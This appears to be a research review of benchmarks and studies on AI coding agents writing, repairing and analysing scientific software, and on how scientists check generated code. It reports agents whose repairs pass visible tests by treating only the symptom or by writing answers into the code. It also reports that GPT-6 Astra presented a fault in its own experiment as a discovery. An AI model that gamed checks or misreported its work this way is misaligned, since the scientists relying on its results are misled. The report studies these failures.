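| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Scores across all 12 models rose from 45–60 percent to 84–98 percent for steps and from 9–27 percent to 69–92 percent for whole problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's score works out to 282 of 287 steps and 59 of 64 problems, so it missed one step in each of five problems.

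The defects affected 155 of the 287 steps, but some correct programs still passed. If those steps had been impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been 46 percent. Several models scored close to 60, probably because they often guessed the convention the test required.

Most entries come from a single run, and one problem is worth 1.6 percentage points. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth on whole problems, but it had originally led Claude Opus 4.8 by only one problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 on the repaired version is also one problem. Every model's score rose by at least 53 points, which is far too much to be luck.

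Hu and colleagues called the models directly, outside any coding agent, so the scores are only indirect evidence about Codex and Copilot.

### Did the repairs make the problems easier?

Hu and colleagues argue that their repairs preserve the difficulty, because they added only what the problems needed to be well-posed and tightened tests that were too weak. But clarifying the problems may also have made them easier.

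Hu and colleagues partially tested this in their audit. They used the repaired tests to re-mark programs that models had written for the original problems, leaving the code unchanged. The models wrote these programs without the clearer descriptions, so any gain at this stage comes from better marking.

| Model | Steps passed originally | Same programs, repaired tests | New programs, repaired problems and tests |
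|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

(All figures are out of 287.)

Better marking alone accounts for 20 to 35 percent of the improvement in steps solved. This is probably an underestimate, because the repairs changed the inputs or outputs of 16 functions, so old programs for those steps could fail even if they were otherwise correct. The rest of the improvement came when models wrote new programs from the clearer descriptions, but Hu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the clearer text from the luck of a second attempt.

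Some of the added text gives the model part of the solution. In one step, the code has to detect whether stripes have formed in a simulated pattern by looking for a peak in a spectrum. The original instruction was to use "some reasonable tolerance threshold". The repaired version specifies the number of bins, how far the peak may lie from its expected position and which SciPy function should find it. The step therefore no longer tests whether the model can design a sensible way to detect a peak, which is a scientific skill.

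The original step didn't test it fairly either, because only the reference author's design could pass. The objection therefore limits what a score of 98 percent means, but it doesn't make the old score of 58 percent valid. SciCode-Verified shows that the best models can carry out a numerical method that someone has described completely, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose a good method themselves. The reviewers all co-wrote the paper, so an outside check of the repairs would be useful.

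### What goes wrong without the notes

Hu and colleagues also ran five of the models on the repaired problems without the expert's notes. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of them.

| Model | Steps, with notes | Steps, without | Whole problems, with notes | Whole problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 82.6% | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.2% | 80.5% | 87.5% | 51.6% |
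| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 90.2% | 68.1% | 78.1% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 83.7% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 40.6% |

Even these lower scores are far above the 4.6 percent that the best model scored in the same setting in 2024, although that was on the faulty version. The new scores may also be slightly too low, because the audit's log places the missing Householder convention in the background notes, and a model that doesn't get the notes probably still has to guess the sign.

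To find out what the notes contribute, Hu and colleagues looked at 31 steps that at least two of the top three models in the table failed without notes and passed with them. They repeated the calculations and traced each failure to the step where it began. Four causes recurred among the failures that were the models' fault, but the paper doesn't report how often each occurred.

**Broken derivations.** One problem concerns tiny particles that laser light holds in a row. Each particle sits in its own trap, with stiffness k_i, and the light scattered between particles also couples them, with stiffness k_ij. The frequency at which particle i vibrates is

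$$\Omega_i = \sqrt{\frac{k_i + \sum_j k_{ij}}{m}}$$

where m is its mass. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the trap, GPT-5.5 left out the effect of the other particles, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness of the trap. With invented values of 1 for the trap, 0.44 for the coupling and 1 for the mass, the correct frequency is 1.20. If the three models made no other mistakes, they would get 0.66, 1.00 and 1.56. None of these numbers looks absurd, and only the derivation shows which is right. The disagreement between the models would at least warn someone who had asked all three.

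**A textbook formula in place of the stated one.** Another problem uses the finite element method to approximate a solution piece by piece. The equation describes a substance that a flow carries along a line while it also spreads out:

$$a\,u' - \kappa\,u'' = 12x^2, \qquad a = 200,\ \kappa = 1$$

Here u is the amount of the substance at each point x. The method multiplies the equation by a set of simple functions w and integrates, which gives the so-called weak form. Because the flow is so much stronger than the spreading, the basic method produces false ripples unless the pieces are very small. A technique called SUPG (streamline upwind/Petrov–Galerkin) suppresses them by adding an extra term to the weak form. When u is a straight line on each piece, the term is

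$$\int \tau\, a\, w' \left(a\,u' - 12x^2\right) dx$$

where τ controls its strength.

The problem specified an unusual weak form, but all three models wrote the textbook version without pointing out the change. When the notes repeated the equations at the step where they were needed, the models used the right ones. The models had the equations in both cases, so missing information doesn't explain the error. Hu and colleagues think the familiar formula overrode the one in the prompt.

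The audit had found eight defects in this problem. In the original version, the formula given for τ contradicted the stored answer, so a model that followed the instructions failed. After the repair the instructions were correct, but the models did not follow them.

This resembles the "linguistic off-by-one" errors that Austin and colleagues described, but it could do more damage in research, where programs are often written to try a variation on a standard method. A researcher comparing a new scheme with the old one could unknowingly compare the old one with itself, and both curves would look reasonable.

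Some errors come from wrong facts about the field. In one problem, the program must calculate how a stack of thin electron layers scatters laser light straight back. A photon, or particle of light, that arrives with momentum k and leaves in the opposite direction has changed its momentum by 2k. The models used k, so the program calculates the material's response at half the correct momentum change, and no error message appears.

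**Bookkeeping slips.** The last case comes from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in small time steps. A Nosé–Hoover chain is a thermostat that adds a variable to slow the atoms down when the system is too hot and speed them up when it is too cold, a second variable to control the first, and so on. A standard program applies the thermostat for half a time step, moves the atoms for a full step, and applies the thermostat for another half step.

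The models' code followed the correct sequence of steps but contained isolated mistakes, such as halving a half-step again or using forces from before the last update. With a time step of 0.01 and a thermostat variable of 10, the thermostat should multiply each atom's velocity by e^(−10 × 0.005), or 0.951, in half a step. A program that halves the step twice multiplies it by e^(−10 × 0.0025), or 0.975.

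A thermostat that runs at half speed throughout can still bring the atoms to the right average temperature, so the most obvious check would not reveal the mistake, even though the atoms' motion over time would be wrong. The models had already learned the method, so the notes served here as a reminder of the details.

Better knowledge might fix two of the causes, the broken derivations and the wrong facts. The other two look more like lapses of attention, which a clear instruction can't prevent on its own, since the SUPG problem already included one.

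### A low score on another benchmark

Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *SciCodePile*. Their benchmark has 200 tasks built from Python functions in public scientific projects, many of them about proteins and genes. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini, solved 12.3 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each.

The score is low partly because of the models tested. Most were small, old or both, and none were among the strongest models of 2026. The tests may also have lowered the score. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, wrote them, and lightweight stand-ins replaced the outside libraries that the original functions used. Two reviewers checked 40 of the tasks by hand and found no problems in 34 and minor problems in 6.

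That review may not rule out faults like SciCode's. It confirmed that the tests matched the descriptions and that the reference programs passed, but SciCode's reference program for the Householder problem would also have passed its own test. To find such faults, a reviewer has to check whether the test accepts other correct programs.

Repeated attempts also barely raised GPT-5.4-mini's score, which was 12.3 percent with one attempt and 15.5 percent with five. If every task had the same 12.3 percent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 48 percent. Instead, the model failed most tasks every time. Very hard tasks would produce this pattern, and so would tests that require something the task description leaves out. A large share of GPT-5's failures came from missing fields, which may be a mismatch in format more than in science.

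Sun and colleagues also trained a model with half a billion parameters on instructions and solutions from the same collection, which raised its score from 1.9 to 9.1 percent. A model that small is unlikely to have learned much science that GPT-5.4-mini lacks. It may instead have learned the habits and formats of the collection, which the test tasks also come from. The 12.3 percent is therefore poor evidence of what the current models in Codex or Copilot can do.

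### Models newer than GPT-5.6

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published SciCode-Verified scores for GPT-6 Astra or the models that followed it. GPT-5.6 Sol left only five problems unsolved with the notes, so that setting has little room to show improvement. Testing without the notes would be more informative.

According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), AI systems had up to 12 hours to improve working programs for 100 scientific coding tasks, and the results were scored on hidden test cases against an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

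These results are impressive, but the task differs from SciCode's. The systems started from a working program and had data to measure their progress, so they didn't have to derive a method from a description. Each system had one run per task. The article doesn't name the study behind the figures, so it's hard to check how good the expert solutions were.

Numerical research code often has to be fast as well as correct, because a simulation can run for days. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives agents 32 programs to speed up. The 16 agents produced correct versions of 26 to 32 programs, so they differed mainly in how much faster they made them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a score of 67.4 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex, scored 49.2 and 47.2 percent. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 programs right but scored only 37.9 percent, less than Kimi K3, which got 28 right. An agent may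 therefore keep a program correct but miss much of the possible speedup.

Scores fall again when the code belongs to a large existing project. *ScienceIDE* (2026) has 85 repair and implementation tasks in scientific projects of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 lines, with a one-hour limit per task. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 64.6, OpenAI's Astra 63.1 and OpenAI's Sol 55.0. The other eleven agents each solved less than 40 percent. The top three are too close to rank, especially as Fable had only one attempt per task. In these tasks an agent must find the right places to edit and follow the project's existing conventions, and *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tests the same kind of work.

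## Can the Codex agent repair and run real scientific software?

The Codex agent can work in scientific projects with tens of thousands of lines of code. Its repairs usually pass every test it can see, but most are incomplete. On *SWE-bench Science*, published in August 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3 percent on the visible tests but passed all the hidden tests in only 40.3 percent of tasks. OpenAI's models also find few of the bugs that nobody has reported to them. In data analysis, Codex often answers a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind.

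### Repairs inside real projects

*SWE-bench Science* contains 119 tasks from 98 GitHub projects in 20 fields. Chemistry has the most tasks, with 24, followed by materials science with 16 and biology with 13. The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the largest has more than two million. The reference solutions add 118 lines and delete 45 on average.

The tasks are of three kinds:

- In 52 issue-driven tasks, the project has a known defect that its developers later fixed. The agent sees a symptom, for example that two ways of calculating the same quantity disagree, but not where the fault is.
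- In 49 expert-exploratory tasks, a scientific calculation runs but gives biased results or behaves strangely, and the agent has to work out why.
- In 18 engineering-integration tasks, a feature is missing, and the agent has to connect several parts of the program to make it work from start to finish.

For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project, a description of the problem, any scientific definitions it needs and some visible tests to run while it works. The copy has no record of later changes, so the agent can't look up the fix. After the agent submits its repair, the hidden tests run in a separate environment. They use other data sizes, parameters and boundary conditions, and some check for answers the agent has written directly into the code. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

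### A cutoff in the wrong units

One chemistry task shows how a repair can pass the visible tests and still be wrong. The program calculates how the electrons in a molecule repel each other, using one formula at short distances and another at long ones. It uses the electron density on a grid of points to choose where to switch, with a cutoff for regions of very low density. According to the benchmark's list of tasks, the program converts the grid to different units but not the cutoff.

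Chemists measure such distances in angstroms or in bohrs, and one bohr is about 0.529 angstroms. Density is per unit volume, so the conversion factor has to be cubed, and one cubic angstrom equals about 6.75 cubic bohrs. A cutoff of 0.001 electrons per cubic bohr (an invented value) should therefore become 0.00675 per cubic angstrom. If the program keeps 0.001, it includes regions where the density is as little as about a seventh of the intended cutoff.

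The electron density of a hydrogen atom gives an idea of the effect. At a distance of r bohrs from the centre, it is

$$\rho(r) = \frac{e^{-2r}}{\pi}$$

With the unconverted cutoff, the program would include everything within 3.84 bohrs of the centre instead of 2.88, or 2.4 times the correct volume. It would still run and return a plausible number.

Suppose the visible test checks one molecule on a grid in angstroms. An agent could pass it by raising the cutoff until the answer is right. That repair would fail a hidden test whose grid is already in bohrs, where the original cutoff was correct. A proper repair converts the cutoff whenever the program converts the grid.

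### What the agents scored

The benchmark's developers tested eight combinations of model and harness. The first two score columns are averages over all tasks, and the last is the share of tasks in which every hidden test passed.

| Model | Harness | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
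| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Codex | 94.1% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Nex N2 | Codex | 93.3% | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Code | 98.3% | 61.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Codex | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Scores on the visible tests are almost useless for telling which agent is better. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5 have the same visible score, but Opus solved 57 tasks and Qwen solved 17. A scientist who accepts a repair because the project's example now gives the right answer is relying on the same kind of evidence.

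Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of 119 tasks. Its visible score is equivalent to passing 117, so nearly all of the 71 failed repairs would have looked finished. The failed repairs were usually partly right, passing an average of about 59 percent of the hidden tests.

Claude Opus 5 solved nine more of the 119 tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that could be partly luck. The lead came from the exploratory tasks, where Opus solved 32 of 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 23. Opus was two tasks ahead on the issue-driven tasks and two behind on the integration tasks.

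The Codex harness solved between 14.3 and 40.3 percent of tasks depending on which model it ran, so the choice of model matters a lot. The effect of the harness is harder to judge because no model ran in more than one harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the GPT-6 models that Codex now offers. Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI's newer models haven't overtaken Anthropic's at this kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 164 points for GPT-6 Astra and 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines software engineering benchmarks. The index covers software in general, so it doesn't show how many of these 119 tasks GPT-6 Astra would solve.

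### Why the repairs failed

The benchmark's makers examined each failed attempt and assigned it a main cause. The table compares Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Code running Opus 5, which also had four failures for technical reasons.

| Cause | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair | 21 | 21 |
| Repair that works only for the cases the agent saw | 19 | 11 |
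| Wrong or missing science | 18 | 24 |
| Repair of the symptom only | 13 | 2 |
| **Total** | **71** | **58** |

The benchmark's own tasks offer examples of what each mistake could look like, though these aren't recorded failures:

- An incomplete repair fixes one part of the program and leaves a related part wrong. One task involves software for magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in the body. The program has to correct the sign of certain spectra, however the data enter it. An agent that corrects the sign in only one of the functions that load data leaves the other routes broken.
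- A repair can work for the cases the agent saw and fail on others. One program calculates tropical cyclone damage near the 180° line of longitude. The longitudes 179.9° and −179.9° are only 0.2° apart, but subtracting one from the other gives 359.8°. A repair that handles one storm's track might still lose the wind on the far side of the line.
- Wrong science means the agent misunderstood what the numbers stand for. In a brain imaging program, each region of the brain has a number as its label. If the program averages a point in region 2 with a point in region 4, it gets region 3, which may be somewhere else entirely.
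- A repair of the symptom makes the visible problem disappear without removing its cause, like adjusting the density cutoff until one molecule comes out right.

These categories overlap. An agent that corrects the spectra in only one place may not have understood why the sign matters, so its failure could be classified as either an incomplete repair or missing science. The counts are therefore rough, but the difference between 13 and 2 for repairs that fixed only the symptom is large. It may help explain why Opus did so much better on the exploratory tasks, which require the agent to trace a symptom back to its cause.

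### More science, fewer solutions

If agents fail partly because they don't know the science, giving them more scientific background should help. The benchmark's makers tested this on the 91 of 119 tasks where they could separate that background from the rest of the material. It included equations, expected properties of the result, diagnoses and suggested repair strategies. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash on these tasks with and without the background, keeping the definitions an agent needed to understand the task in both cases.

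| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the background | 33 (36.3%) | 15 (16.5%) |
| Solved with the background | 29 (31.9%) | 21 (23.1%) |
| Solved only without it | 12 | 3 |
| Solved only with it | 8 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved four fewer tasks with the extra information than without it, although its average on the hidden tests rose from 73.2 to 74.1 percent. The weaker model solved six more tasks with the information than without it.

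The team notes that these comparisons don't establish statistical significance or a causal effect. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome changed in 20 tasks, 12 to 8 against the extra information. If the information made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The 9 to 3 split for DeepSeek is more suggestive, but chance would still produce one at least that uneven about one time in seven.

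The cases where GPT-5.6 Sol did worse led the team to suspect that the agent sometimes trusted the supplied explanation too early or changed too much of the program. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that background information harms strong models.

In SciCode-Verified, by contrast, an expert's notes raised every model's score by a wide margin. Those notes contained the formulas a model needed to write a function from scratch, whereas in a repair task much of the science is already in the code.

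### Are the hidden tests fair?

A low score on hidden tests could also mean that the tests reject correct repairs. SciCode's scores stayed low for that reason, even though its makers had reviewed every problem, so *SWE-bench Science* needs an audit by people who didn't build it. Its paper describes only the team's own checks. The team inspected each task by hand and finalized its problem description before the test writers and the reference-solution writers could see each other's work. It also prepared alternative correct repairs for checking the tests.

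Those precautions address the right danger, but the design makes it hard to avoid. The descriptions deliberately give only the symptom, while the hidden tests check cases the agent never saw. An expert could sometimes work out from the science what should happen in those cases, but sometimes there may be two reasonable answers, as there were for the sign in SciCode's matrix problem. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.9 percent of the tasks here and 64.6 percent in ScienceIDE, which also tests repairs to scientific projects, so the lower score partly reflects the choice of tasks and tests.

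Outside reviews of benchmarks often find problems. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published verdicts on several, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. One benchmark passed, three had flaws, and four others gave too little information for a verdict.

The tests could also overestimate the agent's ability, because many of the issue-driven tasks come from public bug reports with public fixes that the model may have seen in training. Deleting the project's history from the agent's copy doesn't stop the model from recalling a fix it has already seen.

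*AInsteinBench* (2025) instead uses each project's own tests to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Its 244 problems come from only six scientific projects, and each corresponds to a change that the project's maintainers approved. The maintainers' tests reflect what the project requires, although OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench found that such tests can also check for details the agent has no way of knowing. Six projects are also a narrower sample than 98, since an agent that learns one project's conventions can use them on about 40 problems.

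*AInsteinBench* also records whether the agent edited the right files, which helps to distinguish an agent that looked in the wrong place from one that found the fault but repaired it badly.

### Finding the bug first

In the repair benchmarks, agents start from a problem that someone has already noticed. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents an entire project and told them to find and fix as many bugs as possible, with no information about any of them. The test covers 4,068 bugs in 100 projects. Not all of the projects are scientific, but they include packages that scientists depend on, such as NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Astropy.

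To build the test, the team collected bugs that developers had fixed, along with the tests that came with each fix. It used each project's history to estimate when each bug first appeared, then chose a moment when many of them existed at once. The agent receives the project as it stood then. It gets credit for a bug if that bug's hidden tests pass and the project's existing tests still pass.

GPT-5.6 Sol resolved the most bugs, 4.7 percent or about 190. The whole run cost about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, resolved 2.5 percent for $224, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 1.3 percent. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, so the results reflect OpenAI's models more than the Codex agent.

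Lieret and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol different kinds of help on 20 of the projects, which had 684 bugs between them.

| Information given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|
| Names of the files that needed changes | 11.0% |
| File names and the lines that needed changes | 19.2% |
| The same, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% |

The model resolved only about a fifth of the bugs when given the exact lines to change, but three-quarters when given a bug report describing what was going wrong. A scientist who notices an odd result and describes it precisely is therefore doing the part of the job that the model does worst.

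People had also missed the bugs that the agents were scored on, so the 4.7 percent doesn't show how far the agents fall short of a careful programmer. The faulty lines had typically gone unchanged for 481 days, and the developers took another 293 days to fix them. An agent also gets no credit for repairing a real bug that isn't on the list.

Some bugs might be impossible to recognise from the code alone, so the team kept only those that three language models unanimously judged discoverable. Four people then checked a sample of 50 bugs, and at least three of the four agreed with the models on 98 percent of them. The most common kind of bug, at 41.3 percent, made the program produce incorrect output. Such bugs are often the most dangerous in scientific software because the program doesn't crash.

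The model also had more trouble searching large projects. It resolved 13.4 percent of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2 percent in those with more than 500,000.

### Reproducing a published result

Scientists also need software to run complete studies, which may involve several programs. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) introduces AutoMat, a set of 85 claims that specialists chose from recent papers. The agent has to reproduce the work behind each claim, which can include running a simulation, extracting measurements from it, training a model and processing the results.

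A typical claim depends on specialised software and on choices that researchers in the field make without writing them down. Suppose a paper reports that one alloy is stiffer than another. To reproduce the comparison, an agent might have to choose the size of the simulated crystal, the formula for the forces between atoms, how far to stretch the crystal and how long to let it settle. With only two reasonable options for each, the agent could run 16 versions of the study, and they may not all support the claim.

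An agent that fails to reproduce a result may have made a mistake, made different choices from the original team, or found that the claim is fragile. A hidden test can check a repair, but someone who knows the field has to examine how the agent did the work to tell why a reproduction failed.

### Codex as a data analyst

In *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?* (July 2026), Qiu, Wei and Yan tested the Codex agent with its data analysis plugin on business and scientific problems. They don't name the model it was running. The business tests used only five to nine hand-picked tasks from each of four benchmarks. The scientific tests were larger.

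| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical calculations from given values | 921 of 1,100 correct (83.7%) |
| Questions about real biological data | 40 of 77 correct (51.9%) |
| Writing bioinformatics functions: correct form | 207 of 207 |
| Writing bioinformatics functions: match with the reference | 20 of 207 (9.7%) |

The biology test originally had 13 more questions, which the team left out because data or other information was missing. If those counted as failures, the score would be 44 percent.

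The last row probably makes Codex look worse than it was. The team examined the functions without running them, and the comparison of text measures with unit tests showed that a correct function can differ from the reference program. But the gap between the last two rows shows that code with the right inputs and outputs may still do the wrong thing.

Codex was most reliable when the question left nothing to interpret. It got all 60 date calculations right and 239 of 240 calculations of physical measurements. Many of its mistakes came from terms with more than one meaning. One question concerned cells exposed to bacteria, to an immune signal called interferon gamma, to both, or to neither, and asked how much the activity of certain genes was enhanced. With invented values on a logarithmic scale, the two interpretations look like this:

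| Condition | Gene activity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Interferon only | 3 |
| Bacteria only | 4 |
| Both | 7 |

Codex calculated how much more the bacteria raised activity with interferon than without it, which is (7 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 1. The reference answer compared infected cells with and without interferon, which is 7 − 4 = 3. A biologist might legitimately want either calculation, and the question didn't specify which.

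Another of Codex's recorded errors may be a fault in the test. The question asked for the average freight cost per order. Suppose one order has one item, another has three, and freight costs 10 per item. The total is 40, or 20 per order. The reference method joins the orders table to the items table and divides by the four resulting rows, which gives 10. Qiu and colleagues describe dividing by the number of distinct orders as a mistake, but that seems to be what the question asked for.

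In one biology question, Codex used the table mentioned in the question and got all zeros. It matched the reference answer only after switching to a different table. The question referred to the wrong data, but a careful analyst would also have been suspicious of such a result.

The team then added the intended definitions to six business tasks that Codex had failed. Codex solved four and improved on a fifth, but still got the freight question wrong. This suggests that Codex could usually do the calculation once the task specified which one to do. However, people who knew the answers wrote the additions, much as in the early university mathematics experiments, so the results don't show what an ordinary user would get.

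### Handing over a research project

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including designing experiments, analysing data and writing short reports. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks once each without human help. Epoch gave each model about the same background information a new employee would get and marked the work by the standards it applies to its staff.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They stress that this doesn't mean the models did 65 percent of the job, because a person would have to find and fix the faults in every piece of work.

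On research tasks, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. The code ran and the numbers were real, but GPT-6 Astra presented a fault in its own experiment as an important discovery about those models.

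The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from examples, it included too much information.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which Codex and Copilot both offer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of general benchmarks.

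## How do scientists check generated code, and which checks catch errors?

Most scientists check generated code by running it and looking at the output. This catches crashes and absurd results but often misses programs that solve the wrong equation or use the wrong units. Catching those errors requires an independent comparison, and some comparisons work even when the answer to the real problem is unknown.

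### What researchers say they do

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed written accounts from a survey held in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent programming task for which they had used an AI tool, and how they had decided the result was acceptable. Most worked at US universities. About 62 percent mainly used ChatGPT and 12 percent GitHub Copilot. The table shows shares of the 506 accounts, out of 527 collected, that the team could classify. One account could mention several checks.

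| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output, such as a table of values | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or published result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain its code | 2.8% |
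| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI tool | 0.4% |

The table probably understates how much people checked the code. Someone who wrote that they ran the code may also have compared the numbers with what they expected. The team also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned a set of tests. Nearly 29 percent of the same respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they use unit tests regularly, but very few gave tests as their reason for accepting this piece of code.

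The checks varied with the task. In 56 of 100 accounts about plots, the researcher looked at the graph, and several thought no other check was needed. Looking is enough if the request was for thicker lines or a different colour, but it is a poor check of the numbers, because a plot of raw counts can look the same as a plot of counts per unit of energy. In 31 of 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check. A clean run shows that the error message has gone, but the fix may have changed something else. Researchers were more careful with mathematical code and simulations, where 34 of 59 accounts described more than one check and only 7 relied on running the code alone.

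Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with people's confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30) and with their confidence in the tool (0.33), but had no detectable connection with which checks they described or how many. Ratings were higher for plots than for other tasks (4.32 against 4.07) and lower for debugging (3.86 against 4.19).

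Scientists may be trusting the tool instead of checking its code, or short written accounts may not be detailed enough to reveal a real connection between confidence and checking. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which from their data. Either way, a scientist's confidence in generated code is little evidence of how they checked it.

An earlier paper on the same survey, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), looked at which tools people used and how productive they felt. Of the 609 respondents who named a main tool, 77.5 percent chose a general chat tool and 14.4 percent a dedicated programming tool such as Copilot. People who accepted more lines of generated code at once tended to feel more productive, as did people who made less use of testing and code review. These links are weak. The strongest predictor,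 the number of lines, explained about 10 percent of the variation, and a survey like this can't show cause and effect.

Codex is not among the tools the paper names, so the survey mostly describes people copying code out of a chat. A successful run is even weaker evidence that the code is correct when an agent wrote it, because the agent has usually kept working until the program ran.

### Watching scientists at work

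People may not remember or report everything they do. For *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (Huang, Ravi and colleagues, 2025), researchers watched 20 scientists, most of them graduate students, work on their own tasks in notebooks. Three used Copilot, 21 times in total. In 18 cases it completed a line the scientist had started, and the scientists accepted 12 of the suggestions unchanged. They may still have checked these, since a single line is quick to read and the person typing it usually knows how it should end.

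Nine of the 20 scientists used ChatGPT. Those who put its code into their notebooks read it first, and all but one then ran it. This worked well for making plots and fixing errors, but only one of five attempts to use an unfamiliar library succeeded. One scientist, who had asked ChatGPT to explain some code, admitted not knowing the code well enough to tell whether the explanation was wrong.

Unit tests don't fit easily into notebooks, where users write code in blocks called cells and can run them in any order. Only five of the 20 scientists wrote any new functions that a unit test could have called. Running cells out of order also causes errors, because a result can depend on code that the user has since changed. When Huang and colleagues asked the scientists to rerun their notebooks from top to bottom, two could not reproduce their own results. Restarting the notebook and running every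 cell in order would have caught this, and it takes no extra code.

Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, presents software to make agents' results reproducible. It keeps the agent in an isolated environment and helps the researcher track the state of the project's files. Reproducibility makes errors easier to find, but a program with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time.

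O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, compared what scientists said about their checking with records of their conversations with AI tools. The study began with a survey in May 2024 of 199 researchers at one university who had tried such tools. Of these, 180 had tried ChatGPT and 53 had tried Copilot, although all of them could have had Copilot free. O'Brien then interviewed 14 people, most of whom were confident that they could spot faulty code. The records covered only part of their work, but they contained three mistakes that the researchers had missed at the time:

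- One researcher asked ChatGPT to write a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the signal over a window twice as long as the paper specified, and the part that should have merged events close together merged nothing. The researcher noticed neither fault until the interview.
- Another had two pieces of code for checking that participants in an online study were paying attention, and asked which to use. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling. The two pieces gave participants different instructions and different numbers of attempts, so the choice changed the experiment.
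- A third asked for a new feature in a 250-line program that controlled cameras. ChatGPT's version left out the lines that switched the cameras on, and the researcher discovered the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight.

Missing recordings revealed the camera mistake. The smoothing program ran and produced a signal, so running it and looking at the output were not enough to catch its error. O'Brien hadn't set out to find such failures, and 14 interviews are too few to estimate how common they are.

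### Eight projects with coding agents

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects accounts from eight teams that used agents on scientific software, mostly for genetics. OpenAI, which sells Codex, published the report in July 2026, and its employees carried out or helped with three of the eight projects. The teams chose and measured their own work, and Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues did not reproduce every result. According to a shorter OpenAI summary with the same title (2026), five projects used only Codex and three combined it with Claude Code, although one of the teams writes that it used Claude Code throughout.

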